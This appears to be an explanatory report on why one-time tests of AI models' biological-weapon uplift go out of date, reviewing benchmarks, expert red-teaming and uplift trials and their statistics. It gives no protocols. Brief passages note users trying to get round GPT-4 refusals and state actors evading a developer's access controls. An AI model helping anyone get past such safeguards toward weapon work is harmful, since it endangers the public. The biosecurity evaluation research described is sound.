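# Limits of one-time AI capability assessments for biological risk

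## What a biological capability assessment tests and concludes

A biological capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do biological work that an attacker could misuse, or help a person do it. The worry is that a model could give untrained people know-how that only trained people used to have, so that more people could make a biological weapon. Most of these tests concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks. Developers test their models before release. Outside organisations also test them, including SecureBio, which writes biosecurity tests, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

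Any result applies to particular models at a particular date. Anyone who keeps using its conclusion without a new test is relying on a one-time assessment. A model generation is the set of leading models from one period, such as mid-2025. Generations are short. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, counted four new leading models launched during a single trial.

Most assessments are meant to measure uplift, directly or indirectly. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources alone, usually the internet. A model may know a great deal of virology and still give no uplift to someone who could have found the same information with a search engine.

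### Kinds of test

The easiest test to repeat is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score different models. Ho and Berg (2025) compared eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One of the most common benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covers troubleshooting laboratory work. Virologists with internet access average 22.1% on its questions in their own specialties. Another, LAB-Bench, covers the general work of a biology researcher, such as reading figures and checking protocols. METR estimates that VCT cost roughly $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Once a benchmark exists, a developer can run the same questions on every new model.

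A tester observes only a model's answers, and what those answers show depends on the task. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, and then to pick it from a list whose other entries are London, Paris and Rome. Both tasks test knowledge of geography, but the second can be answered by elimination. Likewise, a model that spots an error planted in a published protocol may not be able to help a person whose experiment has failed.

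In an agent task, the model works through many steps on a computer by itself, and the tester checks the finished product. Anthropic describes several such tasks in the report it published with its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026. In one, Anthropic compared the model's performance at modelling and designing biological sequences with that of 57 human specialists. Developers need outside experts to build these tasks, but the runs are automatic, so developers can repeat them on successive versions of a model during training. The tasks involve neither a human user nor laboratory work.

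In expert red-teaming, specialists act as the attacker. They question the model over several rounds, follow up on its answers and judge how useful it was. This mainly requires the time of specialists, who are scarce and whose judgements can differ widely. Anthropic's reviewers used a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the other gave it 0.

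In planning studies, ordinary users write answers or plans, or do computer work, with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience did coding and agent tasks, typically one each. Such studies show what a person and a model produce together, and a control group lets researchers compare that with what people produce without the model. In one exercise without a control group, Anthropic gave five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Every team had the model, so the exercise compared kinds of user and did not measure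 uplift.

In a wet-lab study, people do the physical work and the tester observes whether it succeeds. This work draws fully on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such study. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and found no significant difference in completion of the core tasks between those with AI models and those with the internet alone. By METR's account, the study cost $1.9 million, no more than a large benchmark. Time was the greater obstacle, because the study took four people more than a year and a developer usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Repeating the study on the next model would also require a new group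 of participants.

Whatever the method, testers must choose which version of the model to test. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, output filters and restricted access. Capability tests mostly use a version without safeguards, to find out what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes capability tests from safeguard tests, which check what harmful material still gets through. Capability tests can show that a product's underlying model is dangerous even when safeguard tests show that the product is hard for the public to misuse.

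### The imagined attacker

Researchers cannot recruit real bioterrorists, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins and make assumptions, mainly about the attacker's training and resources and about whether the pathogen is already known or new.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* reports that, as of May 2025, nearly all published company policies had a capability threshold for models that significantly help people with little expertise to make biological weapons. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. Several policies also covered trained scientists and new pathogens, but there was less consensus on these. Anthropic now uses two categories. The first covers a person or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known kind of weapon. The second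 covers a well-resourced team developing a new kind, and the model would have to replace one of a handful of world-leading specialists.

A model can cross one of these two lines without crossing the other. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help the less trained attacker, but judges that it cannot yet replace the specialist. The second judgement has been getting harder to make. In June 2026, Anthropic described its judgement of the earlier Mythos 5 as much less clear than for previous models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

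A result for one group of users does not carry over to another because different people get stuck in different places. A beginner may fail at sterile technique, which a trained biologist mastered years ago. The biologist may instead need a single idea or a check on a design, which would be useless to the beginner. Training also matters when the model makes mistakes. In Anthropic's red-teaming, users who knew how to challenge the model's advice tended to catch errors, while the others carried them forward. So a trial in which novices gained nothing is weak evidence about expert teams, and proof that a model speeds up PhD biologists would not show that a beginner could follow its instructions.

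The novice trial still provides some evidence, though weak, about other threats. METR considers it informative about them because models' benchmark scores tend to rise together across fields. But even one type of attacker could proceed in many ways, and a study has to pick a few. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One warned that finding no uplift on the pathway studied does not rule it out on the others.

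### From a score to a probability of harm

Three steps separate a test score from a statement about risk, and each needs its own evidence.

How well a score reflects a model's ability depends on elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools, user training or further training of the model. A poor score can come from a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or a refusal. Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier version without safeguards because refusals would have lowered them. A good score may overstate ability if the test format made the task easier than the real one. Ho and Berg conclude that poor benchmark results are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good results are highly ambiguous. Many biology benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the results to distinguish between them or rule out added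 risk.

A model's ability helps a person only if they ask the right question, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. Even the people who write the tests have not settled how much of that ability carries over into actual help. SecureBio, one of the makers of VCT, writes in its *2025 in Review* that it is an open question how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk.

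Whether a model's help leads to harm depends mostly on factors outside the model. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks this question into parts for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The parts are the number of people at each level of training, the share who could make the virus, the share who would try in a given year, the share whom others would catch or stop, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die. An uplift study mainly helps estimate the share who could make the virus. If hardly anyone tries, the yearly probability of an epidemic stays low even if that share rises a lot, but a low probability can still matter a great deal because an epidemic could kill millions. Righetti adds that state programmes and other kinds of attack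 need separate analysis.

### The common inference and its premises

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) wrote that the available literature suggested that current language models and biological tools "do not pose an immediate risk", and they called for more work on how future models could change that. Their conclusion covers only the models and tools that existed at the time. A popular summary of research in this area omits that limit: the tested models gave no significant help, so AI does not raise biological risk. This broader argument needs all of the following premises.

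1. The study could have detected an effect. A null result is an outcome in which researchers found no statistically significant effect, and it does not by itself show that there is none. The premise is false if the study had low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Too few participants, or too few successes among them, will bring this about.
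2. The participants used the model well. This is false if they had little practice with such systems or if refusals got in their way. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed, who works at an AI company, expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, and thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.
3. The test resembled the threat. It may have been harder than the real thing or easier. Ho and Berg note that a wet-lab study can understate uplift because it is short and its participants are less determined than a real attacker, and can overstate it because the task is too simple or the organisers provide a laboratory that an attacker would have to find.
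4. Later models do not differ in a way that matters. A successor that can do what the tested model could not makes this false. So, for a claim about "AI" in general, does a more capable model from another company. In June 2025 Ho and Berg could find no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk.
5. The surrounding world is unchanged. This is false once users become more skilled, materials become easier to obtain or safeguards become weaker.

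If the study could detect an effect, its participants used the model well and the test was realistic, it supports the conclusion that these models did not give these people much help with these tasks. Applying that conclusion to later periods also requires the premises about later models and the surrounding world, which the original study's data cannot establish. If any of these premises is false, that does not prove the opposite conclusion. For example, a trial that was too small cannot settle whether AI raises the risk.

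### How a conclusion ages

Most obviously, a sound conclusion goes out of date when a new model comes out. Claude 3 Opus did not meet even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biological risk. By mid-2025 the company had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, mainly because of the model's biological abilities.

A model's tools or users can also improve while the model itself stays the same. METR observes that outside developers may need months to build tools that bring out what a model can do, and by then the original test is over. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes AI agents that coordinate several specialised biological programs, for tasks ranging from experiment planning to laboratory automation. A test of the chatbot alone does not cover such combinations, which the paper warns may open new routes to dangerous capabilities.

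Access and defences also change, sometimes without notice. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more requests though its name had not changed. SecureBio notes in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that safeguards change over time, so a test of them can go out of date. Restrictions may also be less effective than they appear. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of misuse between December and August, and linked significant research efforts to state actors who "routinely evade" its access controls. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, cannot tighten access after release.

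The result also depends on what counts as "other resources". If the control group always has last year's AI, each new model may appear to add little even as people's absolute ability keeps growing. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. To avoid it, some companies fixed the comparison to a particular year. As of May 2025, Anthropic's policy used the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI's used the tools of 2021. But as a fixed comparison ages, it becomes a less accurate measure of what an attacker could now do without the new model.

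Alarming results can also become outdated. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and it was reasonable to fear that novices could now do laboratory work beyond their training. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after the Active Site trial. The trial changed what people could infer from o3's score, although the score was the same. Similarly, a warning about a model without safeguards becomes less serious once the developer adds effective filters, but more serious again if someone publishes the parameters of an equally capable model.

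## Working out what a null result rules out

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who used a language model with people who used only the internet. Neither study found a statistically significant difference. Both were too small to prove that the models added no risk, although some of the coverage treated the results as proof.

### Two early studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two had the internet and one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023, "LLM A" or "LLM B". The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts, four in biology and four in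 security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall score was the square root of the product of its biological and operational scores, so a plan with a 5 and a 1 got only 2.2.

Teams with the internet alone averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

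A confidence interval shows which true effects fit the data reasonably well, which a p-value alone does not. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. RAND's published scores give a 95% interval from about 1.25 points worse to 0.8 points better for the two chatbots together. For LLM A alone, with only four teams on each side, the interval runs from about 1.8 points worse to 2.0 points better. A two-point gain would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 5.5, a large improvement on this scale but still short of the 7 that counts as satisfactory.

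Mouton and colleagues estimated that their exercise could detect a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. A modest effect of the chatbot would have been hard to see partly because scores varied so much between teams. Three extra teams also had a chatbot. Two of them, whose members knew little about biology or chatbots, got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15. The third, made up of experienced chatbot users, got the highest, 5.24. The researchers attributed its success to careful reading of the scientific literature, and its plan also skipped a group review that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

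Safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. The researchers note that they did not test models without these refusals, and wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They had not measured how far the models fell short, so they said it was unclear how long the finding would hold.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study in which 100 people individually wrote answers to five tasks about making a biological threat. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary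 version and lost time trying to get round its refusals. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which group they came from.

With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness. The students scored 0.25 points higher on accuracy and 0.41 points higher on completeness. None of these differences was statistically significant, but OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects.

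Whether the accuracy result counted as significant also depended on a statistical correction. Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive, so researchers making many comparisons often use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Five measures on five tasks in two groups make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics thought the correction inappropriate. They would have a strong case if total accuracy had been the study's main outcome from the start, but if it was only one outcome among many, the correction guards against singling it out afterwards.

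OpenAI raised the more general problem that standard statistical methods mainly protect against false positives, because scientists do not want to announce effects that do not exist. In a test for danger, a false negative may do far more harm than a false positive.

Public accounts of both studies made the results sound firmer than they were. Walsh quotes RAND as concluding that such models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by terrorists or other groups outside government. In its own summary of the report, RAND wrote, slightly more carefully, that the models "did not measurably change the risk". DeepLearning.AI, an education company, covered OpenAI's study under the headline *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and wrote of "negligible additional risk". Walsh pointed out that one study tested writing plans and the other tested finding information, so neither could support a conclusion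 about attacks as a whole. These statements also presented a failure to detect a difference as a finding that there was little or none. Even "measurably" can mislead readers who don't know that RAND's exercise could not measure a change much smaller than one point. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also objected that even if GPT-4 could not give a malicious expert enough help to succeed, that would not show whether GPT-5 could.

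### From written plans to the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that tested physical work rather than work on paper. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task that is common in biological research. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. One person in the internet-only group finished on the first attempt, compared with three in the group with the model. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet-only group and four in the model group. A chemical test then confirmed the intended product for two people in the internet-only group and three in the model group.

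Even if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the first attempt's apparent threefold improvement about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The authors say that their results are consistent with uplift but that the study was too small for statistical significance. A study of this size gives little reason for either reassurance or alarm.

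The Active Site trial was fifteen times as large. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in the Boston area. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After the novices took a four-hour course on using language models, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From late June to late August 2025, the novices worked on their own in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

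The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. They also got these companies' new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in the seventh week. The other group's computers blocked AI tools. Four people in that group later admitted to using them occasionally, but excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

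The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Before the work began, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome, so nobody could choose the most striking comparison afterwards. This avoided the kind of argument that followed OpenAI's study. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

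Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, where 1 would mean equal success. The 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with models that cut the success rate to about a quarter and with models that more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues reported the following results for the separate tasks.

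| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

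The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1. The evidence of help was strongest for growing cells (p = 0.059), where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of the others (p = 0.025). This difference was significant, but it was one of many comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for their number.

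Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps. (Active Site's plain-language summary counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 separate wins would be, because the same people appear in every count and anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. Using a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further. AI access probably did help somewhat, although this did not show up as more people finishing. An attacker would need to finish, but might have longer than eight weeks.

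### Why the trial could miss a real effect

Based on pilot simulations, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large (90% power). In a trial of this size, those rates would have produced about 14 successes in the internet group and 31 in the AI group, but only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded.

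When so few people succeed, the result depends on a handful of them. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. The apparent effect of AI would have changed from a slight disadvantage to a 38% improvement, although neither result would have been statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the success rate observed in the internet group, 6.6%, and found about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. A success rate of 6.6% corresponds to odds (successes divided by failures) of about 0.07. Doubling those odds gives a success rate of about 12%, and tripling them gives about 17%. So if AI models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 12%, a trial like this would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. The planned rise, from 18.8% to 40.4%,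 was also roughly a tripling of the odds, but the tasks were harder than expected, which made the same relative effect more difficult to detect.

After the trial, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. The model used the results on each task to improve the estimates for the others, and it allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success with AI. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The probability of any improvement was about 86%.

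For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's statement that uplift for the average novice lies "between 0.69x and 2.4x" comes from this interval. The raw ratio for the same outcome was 0.79. The pooled estimate is higher because it also draws on the AI group's better results on single tasks. It uses more of the data, but the team chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. It is a reason to think that the AI models gave modest help, but it should not replace the main result.

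Two of these results happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62. In the main result, it concerns people who completed all three core tasks and is based on nine successes. In the pooled analysis, it concerns one typical task and is based on the results of all five tasks. Anyone who quotes the number should say which result it comes from.

### Which effects were still possible

Once a study's results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide than power, because power doesn't take the results into account. A ratio alone can mislead, so it helps to convert it into a success rate. Doubling a success rate from 1% to 2% has very different consequences from doubling it from 40% to 80%.

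A quick way to estimate the largest rise compatible with the primary result is to multiply the internet group's success rate by the upper limit of the ratio. This gives a rise from about 7% to about 17% (6.6% times 2.62). The estimate is rough because it treats 6.6% as exact, and five successes are far too few to establish a rate that precisely. A true ratio of 2.62 would fit the data best if the true rates were nearer 3% and 8%, and chance had raised the internet group's result and lowered the AI group's.

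Two other calculations give a lower upper limit. Hong and colleagues report that their results were compatible with any difference from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the AI group. Adding 6.9 points to the internet group's 6.6% success rate gives 13.5%. For the AI group alone, four successes among 77 people give a 95% interval from about 2% to 13%. So 17% is a generous upper limit and about 13% is a more realistic one, which means that AI access could still have doubled the success rate.

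The finding of "no significant difference" is consistent with AI access having reduced the number of these novices who completed the core tasks, left it unchanged, or roughly doubled it from a low level. It covers only mid-2025 models and novices who had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Reporting this range and these conditions is more useful to readers than reporting only that there was no significant difference, because it shows how large an effect the study could have missed.

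The trial also gives grounds for reassurance about those models. If the true success rate with AI had been 40%, as the researchers assumed when they planned the trial, about 31 of the 77 people in the AI group should have completed the core tasks. Only four did, which would be practically impossible by chance if the rate were 40%. Rates of 25% or 30% are also far outside the interval. Many experts had expected a larger effect, and Active Site is justified in saying that the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large one. The AI group had the best available models and 156 hours in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked, so the result also shows that chatbots in mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks.

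This reassurance is limited because the confidence interval accounts only for chance. It would be no wider if the participants had used the models badly or if the tasks had been unlike an attacker's work. Researchers later examined the participants' conversations with the models to find out how well they had used them. The interval also describes an average. A model that helped one novice in fifty a great deal and the rest not at all would barely change the average, but that one person might be the one who matters. Hong and colleagues found no kind of participant who gained more than others, but they could check this only for the cell-growing task because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

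### When nobody succeeds

Many tests of dangerous abilities end with no successes, but the true success rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, if nobody succeeds in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3 divided by n.

The rule estimates the highest success rate at which a complete run of failures would still have a 5% chance of happening. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For ten attempts, the rule gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. The limit is about 3% for 100 attempts and about 1% for 300.

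In RAND's exercise, for example, none of the 11 teams with a chatbot wrote a plan that the experts scored as satisfactory. Three divided by 11 gives an approximate upper limit of 27%, and the exact limit is 24%. Even if those teams were a fair sample of similar teams, almost one in four such teams might be able to write a satisfactory plan, though the result does show that most could not.

The rule also gives the number of participants needed to rule out a rare success. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest choosing the number of participants according to how persistent the imagined attacker is. If a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they say, a group of at least 100 people would be a reasonable start, because researchers would want to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But if each person has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance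 that all 100 will fail and the study will miss the effect. Researchers would need about 300 people to reduce that chance to 5%.

The attempts must also be independent and representative. Three hundred runs of a model with the same poor prompt may all fail for the same reason, and they would provide little evidence of how the model would perform with a better prompt. The same is true of 300 participants who all receive the same misleading training.

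### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

The Active Site trial was a superiority trial, which tests whether one group does better than the other. To show that two groups do equally well, researchers need an equivalence test. Before the study, they set a margin, which is the largest effect that would not matter. Afterwards, they check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. If it does, they have evidence that any effect is too small to matter. Otherwise, the question stays open, however high the p-value. For a safety question, only the upper end of the interval matters, because the concern is whether the model makes attackers more successful.

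Whether the Active Site trial showed that the models were safe in this respect depends entirely on the margin, the largest increase in completion rates that would not matter. The interval for the difference in completion rates had an upper end of 6.9 percentage points, so the trial showed safety if the margin is 10 points but not if it is 5. Nobody set a margin before the trial, and anyone choosing one now could pick it to get the answer they wanted.

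A strict margin also requires a much larger study. Suppose that AI models made no difference and that 6.6% of people in each group finished. To have an 80% chance of showing that the increase was below 5 points, with the same 5% error rate as the Active Site trial, researchers would need roughly 300 people per group, about four times as many as that trial had. With a margin of 3 points, they would need about 850 per group.

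Even with unlimited money, somebody would have to decide how much uplift is acceptable. After its GPT-4 study, OpenAI wrote that it was not yet clear how much increased access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer would probably change as the technology for turning information into physical threats became easier to obtain. The number of people who might try also matters. An increase of 5 percentage points in the success rate means one more success for every 20 people who make a serious attempt. This is a small change if one person tries every ten years and a very large one if hundreds try every year.

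Romero-Severson and colleagues argue instead that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather have detailed records of where people get stuck and how the model changes what they do. In their own project, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none, and a success rate would not have revealed this. Such records can show how a model helps or misleads people and may suggest which safeguards would work, but they cannot show how often its help makes the difference between failure and success. A developer who wants to release a model because it gives too little help to matter needs an upper limit on that help.

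## Finding out why the model did not help

How long the Active Site result stays useful depends on why the mid-2025 models helped novices so little. If the novices failed because they lacked manual skill, better models may not change much, since a chatbot can't carry out sterile technique for them. The result could then hold for several model generations. If the models gave wrong advice, the next generation may give the right advice, and the result could be outdated within months. If the models could have helped but the novices asked poor questions or overlooked good answers, the result could become outdated without any new model, as people get better at using the ones they have.

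Researchers can't distinguish these causes from a completion rate alone, because an experiment can fail through a bad plan or through clumsy execution of a good one. They also need to know what each person asked, what the model answered and what the person then did in the lab. Active Site kept chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks, so others could examine them later.

### Clues in the trial's own results

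Even without the chat logs, the pattern across tasks was odd. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected AI models to help most with assembling DNA. Based on pilot simulations, they estimated success rates of 58.5% with the internet alone and 85.5% with models. They expected hardly any help with growing human cells (53% and 58%). In the trial, the AI group's clearest gain was in growing cells, and it did slightly worse than the internet group at assembling DNA.

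This result is hard to explain by missing hand skills alone. Growing cells requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Much of the DNA task, by contrast, is planning that a person can do on a computer.

Hong and colleagues found an explanation in the conversations. Participants readily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task the models had to analyse sequences and recommend particular pieces of DNA and reagents, and they often got these wrong. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. The AI group fell behind on only one step, finishing the DNA task.

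Comparisons between tasks need some caution because participants chose what to work on, the tasks opened at different times, and nobody could start producing the virus before succeeding with the cells. Hong and colleagues warn that they cannot cleanly separate the effect of the models from the effects of these design features. Still, the DNA task was the obvious place to look for bad advice from the models.

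### Recounting the DNA task

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND rebuilt the participants' timelines and read their conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026). They concentrated on one decision. Before doing any laboratory work on the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and pick a suitable method for joining them. This decision required no manual skill, and every later step depended on it. The researchers also expected a language model to get it right if the user supplied enough context.

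In the original count, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and the trial's staff recorded 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to make the correct products. On those figures, 44 people knew what to do but could not do it, which looks like strong evidence that hands-on skill was a barrier.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the correct ones somewhere among them, so their requests did not show which pieces they used. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had put together in their last attempt. They found that 23 people had used a wrong combination, in addition to the four whom the staff had already marked as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but joined them by a method that could not work. That left 29 people with a workable plan.

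| Who is counted | People | Share who succeeded (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the AI group | 77 | 16% |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 20% |
| Originally recorded as requesting the right ones | 56 | 21% |
| Used the right DNA pieces in their last attempt | 33 | 36% |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 | 41% |

The number of successes is the same in every row, and only the denominator changes. Of the 44 failures that looked like a lack of hands-on skill, 27 came from people whose plan could not have worked however well they carried it out. The other 17 came from people with a workable plan.

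Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the hands-on step could be "as high as 41%", which is the rate among the 29 people with workable plans, 12 of whom succeeded. Nobody knows how the other 27 would have done with good plans. The success rate for all 56 would be 21% if those 27 had all failed at the bench, and 41% if they had done as well as the others. The true rate is probably in between, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory. The 41% is also uncertain because it comes from only 29 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

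We can also roughly estimate how many more people would have succeeded with better advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had started from a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. If the advice had stayed as bad as it was, but everyone with a workable plan had carried it out perfectly, there would have been 29 successes. So on the most generous reading, bad plans and poor execution prevented about the same number of successes, and neither tacit knowledge nor the models alone is a good explanation for the results of this task.

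The recount has other weaknesses. It was done by people who already knew how the trial had ended, and it covers only one of the five tasks. Using each participant's last attempt was reasonable, but if someone started with the right pieces, failed through clumsiness and then switched to wrong ones, the recount would attribute that failure to the plan. The opposite error is also possible, since some of the 17 people with workable plans may have failed because a model gave them bad instructions for the laboratory work. A wrong choice was also not always the model's fault, because a participant who never gave the model the sequences could hardly expect a correct answer.

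### The same problems with newer models

If the model did not help largely because it gave wrong advice, the result should soon be out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. For example, a 2026 model recommended the correct DNA pieces and method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. The older models also performed much worse with low-quality prompts. The researchers conclude that future studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

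The finding about prompts may matter more than the finding about mistakes, because it means that poor use and wrong advice are partly the same problem. A vague question that got a bad answer in 2025 may get a good one in 2026, even if the person asking has learned nothing. The novices' lack of prompting skill will therefore probably hold them back less in the coming years than some people expected.

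Planning an experiment takes much more than solving one selection problem, though. The trial's participants received a fixed set of DNA pieces and an exact description of the target, and Hong and colleagues say they simplified the task compared with real work of this kind. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) requires models to produce the complete plan. The leading models could do many of the individual operations but did not reliably combine them into a design that someone could carry out. They rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. A typical failed plan looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see its mistakes.

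That is a bad kind of mistake for a novice, who has no way of noticing it. But it may be fairly easy to fix, because an experienced molecular biologist would catch many of these errors with routine checks, and a model could learn to run the same checks on its own plans. In some of the plans the biology was sound, and they failed only because they left out details.

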